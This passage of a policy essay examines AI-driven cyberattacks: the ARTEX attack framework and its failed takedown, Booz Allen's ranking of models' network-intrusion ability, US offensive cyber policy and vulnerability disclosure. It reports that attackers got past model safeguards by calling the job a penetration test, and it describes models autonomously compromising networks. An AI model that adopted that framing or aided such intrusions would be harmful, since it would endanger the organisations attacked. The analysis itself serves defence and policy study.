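But cheap models were also improving, and a better model improves every framework that uses it. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, for example, came out in June. The FBI found that attackers running ARTEX mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because they are capable and cheap and show no obvious safeguards when a user describes the job as a penetration test. A rise in September could have come from the models, ARTEX or both.

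Attackers used several frameworks, which suggests that ARTEX was not the sole cause. Without it, there would probably have been fewer attacks, and they would have come weeks or months later. Unskilled attackers would have been hindered most, since they depend on whatever is easiest to set up. State-backed groups could have used another framework or built their own. This judgement is based on limited evidence, and it would change if someone showed that attackers had tried the older frameworks with the same models and failed.

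Even if the estimate is right, it is a weaker excuse for the developer than it seems. ARTEX looks replaceable only because other people had released similar tools. The release is harder to defend by Shevlane and Dafoe's test of what the whole field should do, because few ordinary criminals could have built any of the eight frameworks themselves.

### Why removing the code changed little

Taking a project off GitHub removes the original page, but people who have already downloaded the code keep it and can republish it. By October there were modified versions, archived copies and copies in other users' accounts, and the FBI also mentions a commercial version, ARTEX PRO. The developer could not switch any of them off, because users ran the framework on their own servers and supplied their own models.

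Of the 8,427 consoles in the crawl data, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the takedown. This doesn't prove that use grew tenfold, since scanners may have become better at recognising ARTEX, and researchers and testers presumably installed it out of curiosity. The publicity may also have attracted new attackers. Still, there is no sign in these data that the withdrawal kept anyone from using ARTEX.

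The withdrawal may have had smaller effects. Attackers no longer get updates from the original page, and a beginner has to find a copy and decide whether to trust it. If the developer had waited, there would have been even more copies. But once a tool has been public for ten weeks, its author has very little control over who uses it, so any useful restriction has to come before release. The developer could have given the code only to known testers, or run it as a service and closed the accounts of people who abused it. Criminals may still get hold of a restricted tool, as they did with Cobalt Strike, though probably not within weeks and for free.

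After the tool's release, the companies that run the models have most of the remaining control. They can cancel stolen credentials and ban attackers' accounts, unless the attacker runs an open-weight model. The NCSC partly blames the rise on illegal resellers of access to AI models, and providers can at least pursue those resellers.

### What defenders can do, and what the open code gave them

ARTEX is so thorough that it sets off a lot of alarms. This helps defenders, but only if somebody responds in time. The FBI says some intruders went from first targeting an organisation to having privileged access in under three hours.

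If a firm's security staff work only from nine to five on weekdays, a three-hour attack that starts at a random time in the week has about a two in three chance of ending before anyone is at work to see the alarm. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) therefore recommends that systems automatically cancel compromised credentials and isolate affected machines, and that staff review the action afterwards. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) Cancelling a password meets one of the NCSC's tests for automating a defence, because it is easy to reverse.

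Most of the attacks could have been stopped earlier. CISA advises putting fewer systems on the internet, installing updates promptly, using login methods that resist phishing, limiting what each account can do and dividing networks into separate parts. None of this advice is specific to AI, which fits the NCSC's view that good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

Open code also helped defenders. They could install ARTEX, watch how it behaved and learn what its consoles look like from outside, which probably made the consoles easier to count. A private criminal tool would have been harder to study. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers have also found security flaws in ARTEX itself. The developer's withdrawal may mean that many copies are never fixed. Those flaws put honest testers at as much risk as attackers, and most defenders have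 no legal right to break into an attacker's server.

But some of the best information came from studying attacks that had already begun, and didn't depend on the release. Check Point learned how attackers use the agents by looking inside the operators' consoles, and CrowdStrike worked from the infrastructure behind the Korean attacks.

The more promising benefit is in testing. In *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, Justin Elze of the testing company TrustedSec discusses what organisations can learn by running these frameworks themselves and where defenders can interrupt them. He also warns that the framework creates a new target for attackers and that automated tests should have limits. The FBI also recommends automated testing, because an occasional test at human speed doesn't show how a network would stand up to an agent.

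The developer defended ARTEX on the grounds that it makes testing cheaper. That might justify the release if thousands of small organisations had used the tool to find and fix their weaknesses, but nobody has published a count. The argument that attackers could have used PentAGI or HexStrike AI instead also weakens the defensive case, because defenders could have used those frameworks for testing and study too.

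## The same argument used to call for national attack capability

ARTEX's developer defended a free tool as an aid to authorised testing. In September 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor, used its tests of hacking models to argue that the United States should speed up its own cyberattacks. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the company calls for "cyber overmatch", a military term for being so far ahead that an opponent cannot compete. Booz Allen sells to defence and national security agencies. According to Defense and Munitions, a market research firm has ranked it the federal government's largest provider of AI services.

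### What Booz Allen measured

The company gave each of 18 American and Chinese models an attacking computer and no attack framework. Half the score measured whether a model could find flaws in software without seeing the source code. One flaw was planted in a small program, and another was a real one in a large software library. The other half measured how far the model got through seven stages of an intrusion, from scanning a company-style network to controlling it completely. Models tried this with and without a stolen password, and Booz Allen checked their progress in the network's logs.

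| Model | Finding flaws | Attacking the network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (15th) | 0 | 27 | 13 |

Mythos took control of the network in every attempt with a stolen password, and it also succeeded from outside the network without one. Three other models took control at least once, but not reliably. Seventeen of the 18 models got into the network.

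Booz Allen warns against relying on the ranking. When it connected Claude Sonnet to an attack framework, the model rivalled Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* identifies Sonnet as the model that had finished 15th. Booz Allen did not test Chinese or open-weight models with strong frameworks. The index therefore leaves out Chinese models paired with such frameworks, which defenders were already facing: the FBI found that ARTEX attackers mostly used Chinese models.

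The results on finding flaws are hard to interpret. Booz Allen writes that nine leading models all scored zero on the real flaw, then that Anthropic's best models identified it and Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web points out this contradiction. The scores also contradict Booz Allen's claim that models of every kind did almost perfectly on the planted flaw, since eight models got zero for finding flaws.

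Adrian Sanabria, a security writer, also objects in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that Booz Allen gives no costs, and he assumes that nobody was trying to stop the attacks. The company calls the network "defended" and mentions intrusion sensors, but it does not describe a security team responding to them.

Booz Allen soon added an addendum that supersedes the original rankings. Sanabria reads the addendum's charts as showing that GPT-6 Astra had joined Mythos in completing the attack reliably. By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place. The best score by a Chinese model for attacking the network had risen from 47 to 70, while the best American score was 86. That Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, can run on an attacker's own computer.

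### From studying attacks to carrying them out

Most of *The Offensive Frontier* is about defence. Booz Allen recommends disrupting attacking agents with deception, setting binding deadlines for critical infrastructure operators to show they can contain an intrusion, and measuring models continuously while giving vetted defenders controlled access to them. But the report's sixth finding is that the United States must also "aggressively develop agentic capabilities that accelerate authorized offensive cyber operations".

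The tests show that models can break into networks, which is a reason to protect networks whether or not the United States attacks anyone. They don't support a call for more attacks, which also depends on the premise that American attacks would reduce attacks on Americans by deterring or disrupting them. Booz Allen asserts that "defense without offensive innovation cedes initiative", but none of its experiments tested this premise. Zhuo and colleagues started from a similar prediction about attackers and concluded that the attack agents should stay in locked test ranges.

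The results also make lasting overmatch through better models alone look unlikely. Booz Allen expected most of the models to match Mythos within six months, and the best Chinese attack score rose by 23 points in under two months. The United States might still keep an advantage through skilled operators or better frameworks.

The company also has a financial interest. Booz Allen (2026) announced the report alongside Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting AI attackers, and said such methods had cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. The Next Web notes that nobody has independently verified this. A contractor to defence agencies can gain from more spending on either attack or defence, though that doesn't make its measurements wrong.

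The US government had already taken the same position in its cyber strategy of 6 March 2026, which promised to use "the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations" and to defeat adversaries before they get into American networks (White House, 2026). It also promised incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. In the introduction, which Defense One (2026) quotes, President Trump called for making the most of American capabilities "for both offensive and defensive missions". The strategy is only seven pages long, so it doesn't specify how much of this work AI agents would do.

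Outside experts found gaps in the strategy. In *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, Fattahi (2026) described a decisive turn towards offence at a time of deep cuts to the defensive agency CISA. This combination matters more if attackers benefit from AI before defenders do, which experts consulted by the National Academies consider likely. Booz Allen agrees and expects the advantage to start returning to defenders only in one to two years.

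### The security dilemma

A state that arms for its own protection can frighten its neighbours into arming too, which leaves everyone less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) applied it to hacking, and argued that two states that mean each other no harm but don't trust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

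A state that wants the option of a cyberattack in a crisis has to get into the target's network beforehand. A state that only wants to defend itself also has reason to break in early, to find out what its rival is planning. Buchanan writes that governments do this with defensive intent, but that the other side is unlikely to see it that way. The victim cannot tell which motive an intruder has, and even one that is only collecting information could later use the same access to attack. The cautious response is to assume the intruder is preparing an attack and break into its networks in return.

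CFR's *Cybersecurity Dilemma* explains that how the victim interprets an intrusion depends on how much it trusts the intruder, how critical the network is and how threatening it finds intrusions in general. An agent in a power company's network would therefore cause more alarm than one in a ministry's press office, whatever its instructions.

Buchanan wrote before language models could hack, and AI could either weaken or strengthen a state's reasons to break into a rival's networks early. If an agent can take over a network in hours, a state has less need to break in years ahead. But its rival also has less warning, which gives it more reason to keep watch from inside the state's networks. Booz Allen's call for overmatch adds to the problem because Chinese officials can read it too. They could cite the American lead in the index to ask for the same kind of programme, just as Booz Allen cites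 Chinese models.

### WannaCry

The strongest objection to stockpiling attack tools comes from the history of EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed for Microsoft Windows. The agency reportedly used it for years and warned Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April, and on 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread by itself around the world, disrupting hospitals in England and many other victims. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

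In June, ransomware believed to use stolen NSA tools spread across the globe for the second time in two months, as Sebenius (2017) reported.

The NSA kept the flaw secret for as long as the exploit was useful to it, which left organisations exposed. An earlier warning would have given slow organisations years to install the patch, instead of the 59 days they had before WannaCry struck. The victims' slowness also mattered, and criminals might have worked out an exploit from the patch, as attackers often do, but the leak gave them a working one.

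An attack agent could leak in the same way, and no single patch would stop it.

### Keeping or disclosing a flaw

The United States makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its charter in November 2017, after public concern about the stolen tools. When an agency finds a flaw the maker doesn't know about, it usually has to submit it to a board with members from ten agencies, including the CIA and the Departments of Defense, State, Justice and Treasury. The board meets monthly, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*.

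The board weighs the value of a patch against the value of using the flaw for national security or law enforcement. It also considers commercial interests and relations with other countries. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker within seven business days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). If the board chooses secrecy, it reviews the decision every year, or sooner if circumstances change. International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* quotes the policy as saying that disclosure is clearly in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases".

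A critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) observed that the process "is policy not law", so any administration can change it. Kenway and Garcia found in *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2021) that it lacked accountability, transparency and public trust.

AI makes it harder to justify keeping a software flaw secret. Secrecy protects a country only while nobody else finds the same flaw. If an adversary had a 5% chance of finding it each year, the risk over five years would be 23%. If AI tools raised the yearly chance to 30%, the five-year risk would be 83%. A government that can easily find new flaws also loses less by disclosing one.

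The yearly review also looks slow. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, so a flaw that only the best model could find in January might be one that anyone could find with an open-weight model by August. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process must change to handle the many flaws AI will discover. Volume alone could overwhelm the process, since a board that meets monthly could not examine thousands of flaws individually.

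### Replies from supporters of offence

Supporters of national attack capability can answer that it deters other states. This is plausible for a government with power grids and banks of its own to lose, but much less so for criminals or anyone who expects to stay anonymous. Deterrence also requires an adversary to believe in the threat, but demonstrating an exploit helps the target fix the flaw. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* criticises the White House strategy for leaving deterrence ambiguous, because some of the strategy's language is about changing adversaries' calculations and much of the rest is about applying force to them.

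A better reply is that hacking an adversary can reveal tools and plans that no laboratory test would. Buchanan accepts this, and told Sebenius that network intrusions are "really useful for defense as well as for offense". But the benefit to defenders depends on how the information is used. A hospital is safer if an agency learns of a planned attack and warns it, but not if the agency uses the information only to plan its next intrusion.

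Realistic testing is the best reason to build capable attack agents, but it provides the least support for using them abroad. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, reports that testing with Mythos exposed flaws in classified government systems. A system's owner can authorise such a test and fix the flaws it exposes. Testers need a skilled agent, but they don't need access to foreign networks or a stock of unpatched flaws. Booz Allen's own proposals for realistic exercises and controlled access require nothing beyond this kind of authorised testing.

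### How to check a defensive claim

Since the same agent can serve a tester or an attacker, its code reveals little about its purpose, as the negotiators of the export controls on intrusion software found with earlier tools. Four observable facts about a programme are more informative:

| Question | Points to defence | Points to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the findings? | Software makers and network owners | Mainly military and intelligence units |
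| How soon? | Within days of discovery | After a leak, or once the flaw is no longer useful |
| What happens to the flaws? | Makers issue patches | The government keeps them with no deadline |
| Where does the money go? | Repairs and the staff to install them | Discovery and attack tools |

EternalBlue fails on the first three. Project Glasswing does well on who receives the findings but less well on money, because Anthropic offered mostly model credits. Booz Allen does not say whether it told the software library's maker about the real flaw in its test. One of its charts labels the flaw a "CVE", an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which suggests that somebody told the maker.

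The US government's record in 2026 is mixed. An executive order of 2 June set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, but it contains nothing about how the flaws they find should reach defenders, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. The government later promised a coordination programme called Gold Eagle. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the promises were overblown but the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The cuts at CISA work against these efforts, since its staff help organisations act on such findings.

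These measures could still make a government look better than it deserves. If it disclosed 95 of 100 flaws but kept the five most dangerous, the disclosure rate would be misleading. It could address this by publishing the number, severity and age of the flaws it keeps, without identifying them. The seven-day deadline can also mislead, because it starts when the board decides rather than when an agency finds the flaw.

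The first three questions also would not reveal attack agents that need no secret flaws. The intruders in autumn 2026 mostly used old weaknesses and exposed passwords, and a government's attack agents could do the same while its agencies reported every new flaw they found. Outsiders would then have to rely on the spending figures, which governments often classify.
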